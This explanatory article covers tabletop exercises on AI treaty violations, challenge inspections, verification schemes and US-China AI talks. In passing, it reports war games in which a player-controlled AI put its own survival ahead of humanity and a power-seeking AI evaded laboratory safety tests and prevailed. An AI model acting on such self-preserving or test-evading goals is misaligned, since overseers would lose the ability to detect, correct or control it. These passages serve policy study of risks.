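# Tabletop Exercises on AI Treaty Violations and Challenge Inspections

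## What an AI treaty compliance exercise is

A tabletop exercise is a guided session in which people in assigned roles discuss and decide how to respond to a scenario. Hospitals, banks and ministries use such sessions to rehearse emergencies inexpensively. In an AI treaty compliance exercise, the players represent governments, and sometimes an inspectorate or an AI company. In the scenario, the governments have agreed, or are about to agree, to limit some AI activity, and one of them comes to believe that another is cheating. The players have to decide what evidence they would accept, whether to demand an inspection, and what to do after it.

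The organisers form a control team, which writes the scenario, answers players' questions and decides the outcomes of their moves. During play, the team hands out new information in pieces called injects. Only the control team knows the full ground truth, meaning what really happened in the scenario. Most of the other terms come from arms control. A compliance dispute is a disagreement between treaty parties over whether one of them has broken the treaty. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, requested by a party or the treaty body.

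Organisers have run exercises on AI negotiations and on AI crises, but no published exercise appears to have followed an AI challenge inspection from accusation to verdict. The closest precedents for the later part of a dispute are exercises on nuclear test bans and disarmament.

### The running case: an undeclared training run

A treaty on AI could limit what developers train, what they release, which chips cross borders or how armies use the results. The example used throughout is a treaty in which State A and State B promise to declare to each other every training run above a compute threshold. A training run is the computation that turns data into an AI model, and a compute threshold is the number of calculations above which treaty duties apply to a run. Large runs stay legal if the state declares them (a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, would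 ban the largest outright). Two years after signature, State A suspects State B of carrying out a run above the threshold without declaring it.

Invented round numbers can illustrate what State A is looking for. In this example, the treaty's threshold is 10^26 calculations, and one AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 calculations a second. A run at the threshold then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is a little over three months for 30,000 chips, or 29 days for 100,000. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the 30,000 chips need 42 megawatts. An outside observer might well notice a building with that much power, but couldn't tell from the power supply alone whether it had been used for a run at the threshold. The same building could have spent those three months answering customers' questions with a model that State B declared long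 ago.

State A has several ways to learn more:

- Satellites can photograph a data center and its substations, and its power use gives a rough idea of how much hardware is running inside.
- Chip records from manufacturers, exporters and customs offices suggest how many AI chips State B owns and where they ought to be.
- Devices in data centers could record what the chips do, if both states trusted the devices.
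- Inspectors can walk in, count the hardware, ask for logs and question the staff.
- Whistleblowers can reveal things that no instrument picks up, such as the purpose of a run, and they can also be mistaken or lying.

Satellites are part of a state's national technical means, its own ways of watching another state from outside. Every item on the list will miss some violations and produce some false alarms.

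A developer in State B can also rent chips in a third country. The practice is common enough to worry the US government. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions new US restrictions in November 2026 that cover overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power. Unless the treaty says who must declare a run on rented chips, State B may be able to read the text in good faith as not requiring it to declare one.

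### Six stages of a dispute

The dispute begins, in a sense, when the parties negotiate the threshold, the contents of a declaration, the grounds for an inspection and how long a host has before it must admit inspectors. They will argue later about whatever they leave vague. If the treaty does not specify whether inspectors may read training logs, two delegations will argue about it at the gate of a data center as the deadline for access approaches.

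The next stage is detection. Suppose State A sees power use jump at a site that State B lists as an ordinary commercial cloud facility, and an engineer who has left the company says that a large model was being trained there. Neither sign is strong evidence. State A must decide whether to request an inspection, knowing that a convincing request would reveal what it knows and perhaps who told it. State B can agree, stall, or offer something smaller, such as a written explanation or a tour of one hall.

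During the visit, the inspectors look for traces of the run while the host protects secrets that may have nothing to do with it, such as customers' data, a company's methods, or military work on the same machines. An honest host and a guilty one can behave much alike at this stage because both would rather keep inspectors out of certain rooms.

The inspectors then write down what they found. Governments, or a treaty body in which governments vote, usually decide whether the facts amount to a violation, which the inspectors may have no mandate to judge. Finally, State A chooses its response. It may drop the matter, ask for a second visit, impose sanctions, leave the treaty, or begin an undeclared run of its own.

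Real disputes would not keep to this order. A leak to a newspaper can force a response before anyone has asked for an inspection, and a failed inspection can send the parties back to negotiate better rules. Organisers can also start an exercise at a later stage by describing the earlier ones in the scenario and having players deal with the consequences.

### Enough evidence for whom?

Two neighbours agree that music after eleven at night must stay below 50 decibels at the shared wall, and they agree on which meter to use. One night the meter shows 54, which proves a violation by the standard they set. The neighbour who complained may still do nothing, because he has to live next door to the other man for years and suspects the residents' association would think 4 decibels too little to fight over. On another night the meter shows 46, which is within the limit. But he lay awake for an hour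 before fetching the meter, and he tells the other residents that the man turned the music down when he saw the light go on.

Evidence is technically sufficient if it meets the standard of detection or clearance agreed in advance. For it to be politically sufficient, a treaty party's government must be willing to act on it, or to drop an accusation because of it, and able to defend that decision at home.

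The technical finding and the political decision can differ in either direction. Inspectors may find logs that prove a run of 1.1 × 10^26 calculations, and State A's cabinet may decide that a 10 percent excess is not worth losing a trade deal over. Or the inspectors may find nothing, and State A's parliament may conclude that State B used the ten days before the visit to clean up. Better instruments help with the technical question but may do little for the political one. An exercise can show this in a way that a laboratory test of the instruments cannot, because it makes people defend a decision.

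### Could anyone verify such a treaty?

The best available assessment is that states cannot yet verify compliance with a treaty like the one in the running case, but may be able to within some years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues sorted possible agreements into five families and assessed whether states could verify each now and after five years of serious effort. Agreements to pool resources for a common goal have good prospects even today, because members of a joint institution can usually see what it is doing. States could also verify agreements to share knowledge or chips, provided that the sender can accept the risk of misuse. They could not yet verify agreements to prepare to detect and respond to computational emergencies, but might be able to after the five years.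 Rules on what happens inside data centers, the kind that State A and State B have signed, are not verifiable now but would be by then. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the prospects are "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years.

One state cannot reliably observe the computations in another's data centers from outside. Satellites and intelligence work reveal large-scale activity, such as investment in chips and power plants, but learning the rest requires cooperation. Harack and colleagues describe a Prover, the state that tries to show that it is keeping the agreement, and a Verifier, the state that weighs whatever it can learn. They propose that states install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centers and build another data center, checked by both sides, that can run the necessary computations without exposing private data. Chips are the natural place to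 attach controls because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects.

The report deliberately makes four pessimistic assumptions that make its task harder, and all four matter to State A. First, developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency. The 30,000 chips of the running case could then be split among ten inconspicuous sites, each drawing about 4 megawatts. Second, better algorithms may get far more out of the same number of calculations, so a threshold that catches dangerous models in the treaty's first year may miss them in its fourth. Third, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. Fourth, future treaties may have to cover that work. The last two assumptions produce what the report calls the transparency-security tradeoff. State B may think the openness that would prove its innocence would also make it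 less safe.

None of this has been tested in an exercise, and nobody has tried the full scheme on a suspicious rival. The five-year estimate assumes serious effort and starts only when governments begin that effort. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine on defence and strategy, is more pessimistic about AI arms control in general. It points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, which makes cheating hard to detect and states unwilling to disclose what they have, and that the pace of innovation leaves great powers reluctant to accept any constraint. The two works are closer on detection, since Harack and colleagues concede that it is a problem for now and propose hardware to solve it, but hardware will not make a reluctant government want the treaty.

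The date of the scenario therefore changes what the two states dispute. If it is set in the present, State A has satellite pictures, an informant and the right to demand an inspection, while State B must find a way to prove that a run did not happen. If it is set after the devices are in place, the states argue over whether anyone has tampered with them and whether State B owns chips without them.

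### Why simulate it, and where the real talks stand

No AI treaty of this kind exists, so researchers cannot study records of real disputes as they can for older treaties. Simulation is an imperfect substitute, but it lets observers record how people behave, including which sign made a team suspicious, what the team asked to see, and when it stopped believing the answers. Experts on military AI see a similar gap. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, complained that there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said.

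The United States and China, the governments most likely to be in the positions of State A and State B, have held talks on AI. They first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian newspaper report based on Chinese radio, says the delegations discussed technological risks and global governance, and that Beijing objected to US restrictions on its AI sector. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led another round in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi then met at the White House and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The US account of the summit, quoted in War on the Rocks, said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026".

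It is unconfirmed whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the dialogue is a separate meeting between their officials. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the date of the dialogue as 27 November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin on what the two sides should discuss next, still carried a note that the meeting would take place in November.

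The September arrangements contain no verification measures. War on the Rocks classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce secrecy between rivals, like the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. The agenda Bessent set out before Shenzhen does not go much further. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

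The Shenzhen talks produced one understanding of some substance. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents want humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a much vaguer Chinese version, in which Xi calls for AI to remain under human control. VOA noted that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also concerns military AI, where Harack and colleagues see the poorest prospects for checking detailed rules.

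The incident channel is the closest match to the running case, but only a partial one. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Even this would require them to negotiate, on a small scale, what counts and who must declare it. But the channel is for warnings that a government chooses to send, and State A is dealing with a government that has chosen to stay silent. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in the same report, thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most the US-China relationship can accommodate.

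## Choosing the question, the format and the teams

The dispute between State A and State B is too big for one afternoon, so organisers have to choose the part they want to learn about. That choice largely determines who must take part. A dozen people playing State A's cabinet are enough to find out how much evidence it needs before it demands an inspection. Finding out whether State B would admit inspectors when it has nothing to hide requires someone to play State B without knowing everything that State A knows. Exploring what the two governments would sign calls for negotiators with a draft treaty in front of them. Testing whether six inspectors could find traces of a three-month training run in two days calls for players who know data centers, and a site for them to search, or at least a floor plan and a folder of records.

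Exercise designers have many questions to choose from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an overview that draws on 18 expert interviews, notes that the field has yet to examine many questions of implementation in detail. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, urges US policymakers to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most tasks as well as people can. That exercise would need more than one format. American officials around a single table could debate when to intervene, but whether a particular intervention would work depends on how China responds, so someone would have to play China to test it.

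### One government's committee

In most published exercises about AI, the players all represent one government. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise of this kind in enough detail for others to copy it. The report is the after-action account of one scenario in the Day After AGI series run by RAND, an American research organisation.

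A session lasts two hours and needs 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. The organisers choose them for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. In the Robot Insurgency runs, the players formed the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. The role-play is light. The player representing the Treasury, for example, looks after its interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary.

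In the first turn, the players receive intelligence reports and public information about a crisis that has just begun. An expert briefs them and answers their questions, and their fictional staffs suggest courses of action. The facilitator then leads them through aims, options and likely consequences until they have advice for the president. By the start of the second turn, the crisis has worsened or changed unexpectedly. In Robot Insurgency, a week has passed. The players hear another briefing, discuss the crisis again and review their earlier advice. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are much as they are today unless the scenario says otherwise.

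Note-takers record the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities that players wished the government had, and the plans (RAND calls them playbooks) that someone should have written beforehand. Analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and publish an after-action report.

RAND kept the sessions short and required no preparation so that it could repeat them with different audiences. Smith and colleagues report four Robot Insurgency runs with 50 players over two months from spring 2025. In one run, 12 of the 14 players were analysts; in another, nine of the 12 were junior analysts; and in the last, all 11 were current or former government principals and staff. Differences in outcome between runs may therefore be due to the players. RAND has since reported on other scenarios, and its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* claims to have run "hundreds" of these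 simulations.

In the running case, a committee exercise could show how State A's leaders read the evidence, whether they request an inspection, what they make of the inspectors' report (which is part of the verdict), and how they respond at the end. The control team would supply the negotiation, the visit and every move by State B as background. The format's worst gap is that it cannot show how the accused state reacts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran six times, in which a Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months for $200 billion appears only as reports from US intelligence. A player who doubts the reports can question the expert, but nobody in the room represents China.

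A treaty also makes the rule about preparation harder to follow. RAND's players can rely on what they already know because the scenario's world is nearly their own, but none of them has heard of the treaty between State A and State B. If half the committee misremembers the deadline for access, confusion about the rules will look like a disagreement about the evidence when someone reads the notes. Reading one page of treaty text aloud at the start would probably prevent this, and would take ten of the 120 minutes.

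### Adding the accused state

When a second team plays State B from another room, it can refuse, stall or make a counter-offer, and State A has to deal with an answer that no scenario writer planned. Each team gets a private briefing. The control team collects their moves, works out the consequences and tells each side only what it would really have learned. This format can show detection, the request for an inspection, the response and, if somebody plays the treaty body, the verdict. It shows little of the visit itself, because the control team usually just gives both sides a written summary of what the inspectors saw.

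The drawback is that this requires more people and a control team whose judgments shape the result. Suppose the control team decides that State B could have wiped its training logs in the ten days before the visit. If State A then distrusts a clean report, it is partly reacting to that decision. Organisers should write down such rulings and the reasons for them before play starts, so that critics can distinguish the players' choices from the control team's influence.

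In some AI exercises, participants have played more than one power. In April 2025 a US think tank ran a session in Washington on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Participants played the CIA, the State Department and China, among others, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about a race to advanced AI, teams play governments and technology companies. The rivals in both exercises compete or face a crisis, but neither exercise appears to start from a possible treaty violation by one of them.

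### Rivals at the same table

Americans who play China can only guess how China would act. If Chinese and American experts both take part, the exercise can also build confidence between the two countries. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), written after a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, lists tabletop exercises among possible confidence-building measures, along with the sharing of incident reports. States that play together learn how the other side handles an emergency, and they may find risks that neither had considered. Shoker and colleagues think that track 2 talks, meaning unofficial talks between experts, would suit exercises between competitors. They name two possible hosts: NATO's cyber defence centre, which already runs a large annual exercise, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research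 institute. A Chinese delegation seems unlikely to accept an invitation from NATO, however, and Shoker and colleagues concede that where trust is low, "even simulation exercises can be difficult to organize."

At least one track 2 dialogue has tried it. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a former senior US official describes a role-play in which one country's weapon hits another country's plane and kills the pilot. The organisers gave the countries names like Green-Land and Blue-Land. One purpose was to have a side try to prove that it had meant no harm and that the algorithm was at fault. The participants soon recognised that states as hostile as the United States and China would not believe this explanation from each other. The official thought this had been "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had come to discuss broad principles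 and now saw that they would have to go into detail.

That is some evidence for the 2023 proposal, though it is only one anonymous American's view of what Chinese colleagues learned. The same official assumes that somebody at every meeting has the job of collecting information on the Americans. This is a serious drawback for an exercise about cheating, because a US team that explained which signs would make it suspicious would be telling China which signs to hide. Rivals could play the running case together with fictional states and invented sensors, but the exercise would then reveal less about how either government would behave. Organisers who want candid answers about detection should use players from one side and keep joint sessions for questions on which both sides gain from openness, such as what an inspection request should contain.

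### Negotiations and inspection drills

In a negotiation exercise, the players write the rules. The one clear example on AI took place on 27 April 2026, when a Washington nonprofit gave students a draft treaty on AI in nuclear command systems. Erath (2026), who chaired the session, explains in *Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation* that five teams played the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty. Each team had a summary of its national position, including red lines, and met privately between joint sessions to take instructions from its capital. The teams did not reach an agreement in the two and a half hours they had.

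This format covers only the negotiation, so players can insist on a clause without ever having to live under it. In ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), the organisers of a July 2026 UN forum session made a similar complaint, that tabletop exercises rehearse who decides what in an emergency while nobody tests the treaties and policies themselves. They proposed their own simulation method but gave no results. The complaint goes too far, since Erath's students spent their afternoon on a treaty text, but it does suggest a useful second step. Exercise organisers could give the text negotiated by one group to another group and let State A accuse State B under it. The second group would soon find whatever the first had left vague.

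An inspection-team drill, by contrast, takes the treaty as given and concentrates on the visit, with some players as inspectors and others as the host's escorts. It can also show the factual part of the verdict, since the inspectors have to write a report, but it can't cover the politics before and after the visit. Strictly speaking, a drill in a real building isn't a tabletop exercise. In a tabletop version, the inspectors would ask for floor plans, chip inventories and computer records instead of touring a site.

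Either version is laborious for the control team. In a committee exercise the ground truth can be a single sentence, but in a drill the team needs records for 30,000 chips that stay consistent when inspectors compare power bills with job logs and serial numbers with customs forms. Inspectors will reasonably take a mistake in those records for evidence of cheating. We know of no published drill of this kind at an AI site, so the claims here about its strengths are based on argument rather than on results from play.

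### The exercises found so far

A search for exercises on AI agreements, including exercises from China, Europe and the UN, mostly turns up exercises on AI crises. The European ones follow RAND's model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet whose country had funded an AI model that criminals were exploiting. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers another set of RAND exercises, on AI-made viruses. In the Hoover Institution's game about a Taiwan crisis, catalogued in *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024), players had to decide how to use a new AI tool as tensions rose.

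On the UN side, UNICC (2026), the UN system's computing centre, held a session in Geneva on an AI-driven cyber crisis for staff of international organisations. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) includes data from a tabletop exercise on procurement and assurance measures for military AI, which compares the priorities of different regions. One scenario in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) does include an agreement, a declaration on AI in nuclear command signed by all nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel. The declaration is part of the setting, however, and there is no sign that players dispute whether anyone has kept it.

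In the table, "yes" means players went through the stage in a scenario with an AI treaty. "Similar" means they did something comparable in a scenario without one, such as working out who was behind an attack. A dash means no sign of the stage was found.

| Exercise | What was played | Negotiation | Detection | Request | Visit | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erath, 2026 | Five state teams, treaty on AI in nuclear command | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
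| DefenseScoop, by 2024 | US and Chinese experts, AI weapon kills a pilot | – | – | – | – | similar | – |
| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | US agencies and China, trouble at an AI laboratory | – | similar | – | – | – | similar |
| Smith and colleagues, 2025 | US committee, cyberattack of unknown origin, 4 runs | – | similar | – | – | – | similar |
| Predd and colleagues, 2025 | US committee, Chinese AGI programme, 6 runs | – | similar | – | – | – | similar |
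| Shenk and colleagues, 2026 | AI-made virus and a weapons race, 10 runs, 119 players | – | – | – | – | – | similar |
| Shamir and colleagues, 2026 | Cabinets in three European countries, AI-enabled cybercrime | – | – | – | – | – | similar |
| Schneider and colleagues, 2023–24 | US–China crisis over Taiwan with a new AI tool | – | – | – | – | – | similar |
| UNICC, May 2026 | International organisations, AI-driven cyber crisis | – | – | – | – | – | similar |
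| UNIDIR, 2026 | Regional priorities for buying and assuring military AI | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Institute for Security and Technology, October 2025 | Declaration on AI in nuclear command as a setting | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The columns for the request and the visit are empty, and the only "yes" is for a group of students who didn't finish their treaty. No exercise run by a Chinese institution alone turned up either, although ministries and armies in any country may hold such exercises without publishing anything about them.

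### What really happened at State B's data center

Whatever the format, the control team has to decide what State B did. Suppose every run opens with the same two signs, the jump in power use and the engineer who has left the company. At least four stories fit them:

- **No violation.** The 30,000 chips spent three months answering customers' questions with a declared model. The engineer mistook a series of small, legal tests for one large run.
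- **An accident.** The company meant to stop training after 87 days, at 9 × 10^25 calculations, which needed no declaration. The model was still improving, so the staff went on for another 20 days, and nobody noticed the total pass the threshold on its way to 1.1 × 10^26.
- **A rogue company.** The company planned a run above the threshold from the start and logged it as customers' work, which deceived State B's own regulator as well as State A.
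- **A deliberate breach.** State B's government ordered the run and has coached the staff for a visit.

State B's team can receive the same briefing in all of these cases except the deliberate breach: as far as it knows, there was no undeclared run. Its denial is then sincere, but it is false in the cases of the accident and the rogue company. State A's players tend to need this explained afterwards, because people naturally treat whether State B is lying and whether the run happened as one question.

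The Soviet biological weapons programme is a model for the deliberate breach. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts how the Soviet Union secretly developed the weapons under a convention that had no formal inspection process, until defectors exposed the programme. Support for the accident scenario is more recent. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (September 2026), Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warns that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the affected country might struggle to tell this from an ordered act. The players in Green-Land and Blue-Land had the same difficulty.

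RAND did not vary the truth in this way. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, the players began without knowing who was behind the attack and learned in the second turn that it was uncontrolled AI agents. A fixed story suited RAND's aim of collecting the issues that such a crisis raises, and it makes groups easier to compare. In an exercise about accusations, however, if State B is guilty every time, a team that always accuses always looks wise, and the organisers learn nothing about false alarms. Players would also learn the answer from one another, because only a few dozen people in any capital are invited to these exercises.

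Using the four stories equally often would only partly solve this problem. Three of them involve an undeclared run, so a team that always alleged one would still be right in three exercises out of four. It would be better to make "no violation" the truth in half the exercises and divide the rest among the other three stories. The players should know that the truth varies, but not the odds.

This makes sessions harder to compare, but a committee exercise can preserve some comparability. The control team can keep the first turn identical in every session and draw lots during the break to decide what actually happened. All the first turns can then be compared, and the facilitator cannot give the answer away during them because nobody has chosen it yet. This does not work if State B has its own team, because a government that ordered the run has to know about it from the start. None of the AI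 exercises in the table appears to have tried either arrangement.

### Who else needs a seat

The rogue company needs its own player, with a private briefing, in addition to the two state teams. If the same players speak for State B and the company, the company cannot keep anything from the government. The European exercises suggest that the relationship between government and company matters a great deal. Shamir and colleagues found that officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. The state had also backed and funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting the state's own failure. State B's government could easily be in the same position when the inspection request arrives.

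The exercise also needs a team to carry out the inspection. The former official in DefenseScoop's report doubted that either the United States or China would let the other's government lead an investigation into an accident involving its military, and the dialogue was instead trying to draft standards for such investigations. In the running case, a treaty body does the inspection, with a few players as inspectors and perhaps a council that votes on their report. Nuclear exercises have already used such a role. VeSPoTec's *Irreversibility and Compliance in Regional Nuclear Disarmament*, an account from a German research project on verification, describes an exercise with fictional states that differed widely in their nuclear capabilities and stocks of material. The exercise suggested that one standard set of measures might not work for every state, and that measures fitted to each one, with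 support from a verification body, would be more effective. The same issue would arise with AI if State A had hundreds of data centers and State B had six.

State A's cabinet can drop an accusation with no political consequences unless the exercise includes a legislature. Adding one brings out the political side of the evidence, because a minister then has to defend the decision to hostile questioners. Erath's exercise created this pressure through the delegations' instructions, which told the US team what Congress would expect. One or two sceptical players who can answer back would probably create more pressure than written instructions.

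Third states matter most when the evidence is in their territory. If State B's developer rented chips abroad, the host country decides whether anyone may inspect them. Other countries may have satellite images that State A lacks, or a vote in the treaty body. Their presence also means State A must decide with whom to share its intelligence. The European officials faced a similar choice when they debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted partners or widely, even with potential adversaries.

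Five players for each state, three for the treaty body, and two each for the company, the legislature and the third states make 19, not counting the control team. RAND's format allows a maximum of 16. The control team can save four places by playing the legislature and the third states itself, through injects such as a hostile parliamentary question or a refusal from the country where the chips are. The company should keep its own players, because they may be the only people outside the control team who know what the chips were doing.

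## Playing the negotiation: how much verification teams demand

When State A and State B negotiate their treaty, each has to decide how closely to monitor the other and how much monitoring to accept in return. A clause that lets State A inspect ten sites a year will normally let State B do the same. Players have bargained over limits on AI in a few exercises with public accounts, but only the student exercise of April 2026 clearly presented them with a verification clause. In two games by the AI Futures Project, a research group, the main question was whether to have an agreement at all, and neither game asked players how many inspections would be enough. The best evidence on that comes from the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963.

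### Five delegations and a menu

On 27 April, students from American University's Semester in Washington programme became the first to try a new simulation by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The draft treaty they received already contained its central rule, that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and they had to finish the rest of the text. All five delegations (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) accepted the principle in general terms.

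The draft mostly let each state choose from what Erath calls a "menu" of ways to assure the others that it was complying. Some players liked the flexibility, while others thought it left too much room for cheating. A state might, for example, describe its launch procedures in writing when its rivals would much rather examine its software.

The delegations spent most of the opening session reading out formal positions, so the real argument came in the last session. China wanted to tie the treaty to No First Use pledges, promises not to use nuclear weapons first. The players also discussed whether Israel and North Korea should be able to join. Verification was the hardest point. According to the US delegation's instructions, Congress would expect robust verification and American industry would need protection from foreign inspection of its technology, so the team had to ask for access that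 it could not easily grant in return.

Near the end, the players discussed a compromise that would require every state to use several means of verification but leave it some freedom to choose which. It attracted interest, but they had not reached consensus when the two and a half hours ran out. Most thought they would have struggled to agree even with more time.

The US team asked for strict verification because its instructions required it, so the simulation doesn't show that American delegations demand stricter verification than others. Erath says the simulation was meant to mirror real negotiations that run into trouble over verification, and that it "ran true to form". That makes it a good lesson for students, but the organisers had largely scripted the disagreement beforehand. China's demand for No First Use pledges may also have come from its briefing.

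The players had more freedom in how they reacted to the compromise. But a reader who hasn't seen each team's red lines can't tell whether a delegation refused by choice or because its instructions didn't allow it to accept. As chair, Erath suggested several compromises himself, and he doesn't say who proposed the last one.

Several players said afterwards that a treaty would have been relatively easy to agree if their capitals had not been involved. If they were right, the students would probably have settled for looser verification than their instructions required. This may be the most useful evidence, because it is about as close as the exercise came to showing what the students would have demanded without instructions.

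### Who can afford to walk away

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario about the near future of AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues report that more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people informed it. The project's exercises cover more than a treaty negotiation. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes one with about a dozen people around a conference table, among them a US president, his chief of staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which AI became more capable. Adler played the AI, and a roll of the dice gave it values that put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

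One participant in two later games has published a short account of them. A confidentiality rule kept the author from saying who else took part or which role the author had played.

In one game, the US government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily. In the other game, China's government was the worried and competent one, and it would accept neither the risk of extinction nor American dominance in AI. Most other players acted as they expected their real counterparts would. China failed to get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

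The player attributes the difference to each country's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, meaning what it could expect without a deal. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, so its alternative was to win the race and accept some risk of losing control of the result, while China's was to lose the race. When the United States proposed a pause, China was therefore ready to accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the benefits. China made a counterproposal, but even an economic partner like Brazil was afraid to support it against the United States. When China asked for a pause, it had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and did not want to stop.

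This explanation is plausible, but two games can't establish it, because they differed in more than which country made the proposal. The leading power wanted a pause in one game but not in the other, which could account for the whole difference. The China-led game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, thought China could have bargained more aggressively. Chance also played a part, since the AI player drew the AI's goals from a range of possibilities and got a power-seeking system, whose faults the US laboratories' safety tests missed.

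The player does not describe anyone demanding an inspection, but the idea of an alternative to a deal can be applied to verification with simple arithmetic. The argument below uses invented numbers, and no exercise has tested it.

Suppose State A values a treaty that State B keeps at 100 and a treaty that State B secretly breaks at 0. Let *p* be the chance that State B cheats without being caught. The treaty is then worth 100 × (1 − *p*) to State A. If having no treaty is worth 60, State A should sign as long as *p* is no more than 40 percent. If State A is well ahead in AI and having no treaty is worth 90, it should sign only if *p* is 10 percent or less. It now needs much stricter verification because it has more to give up, even though it dislikes being cheated no more than before.

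Inspections can also expose the secrets of the country that admits them. If State B's inspectors would learn secrets worth 5 to State A, which is ahead, State A can tolerate a *p* of only 5 percent. If the secrets are worth more than 10, it should refuse the treaty even if verification is perfect. A state that is ahead may therefore demand the most verification and be the least willing to host it. The US delegation in April had instructions of this kind, though the organisers based them on American politics rather than a calculation.

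### A verification plan tested on paper

The AI Futures Project has also worked out how such a deal could be verified. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Semafor (2026) described it as a call for the two countries to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research.

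*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing for Plan A, outlines the verification scheme. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips by putting auditors in the factories. They would trace existing chips through customer records and the power use of large data centers. They would then move the chips to licensed sites where each side could audit the other and install monitoring devices, which would take one to two years to get ready. The project estimates that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and calculates that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

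Whether 98.5 percent is enough depends on what the treaty forbids. If State B owned two million chips like those in the running case, the missing 1.5 percent would be 30,000 chips, enough for an undeclared run at the treaty's threshold in a little over three months. State A could know where nearly every chip was and still miss the violation it cares about. Plan A accepts the gap because it aims to prevent a decisive advantage, and one hidden run at that threshold would not provide one.

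Nothing published indicates that anyone has tested this scheme in a game. The US-led game had a similar premise, but the player's account does not describe anyone tracing chips, auditing a site or trying to deceive an auditor. The project's own public test was writing the scenario. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), Turner and Kokotajlo explain that they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause at a certain point in the story, then realised that much of the technology for verifying it did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it.

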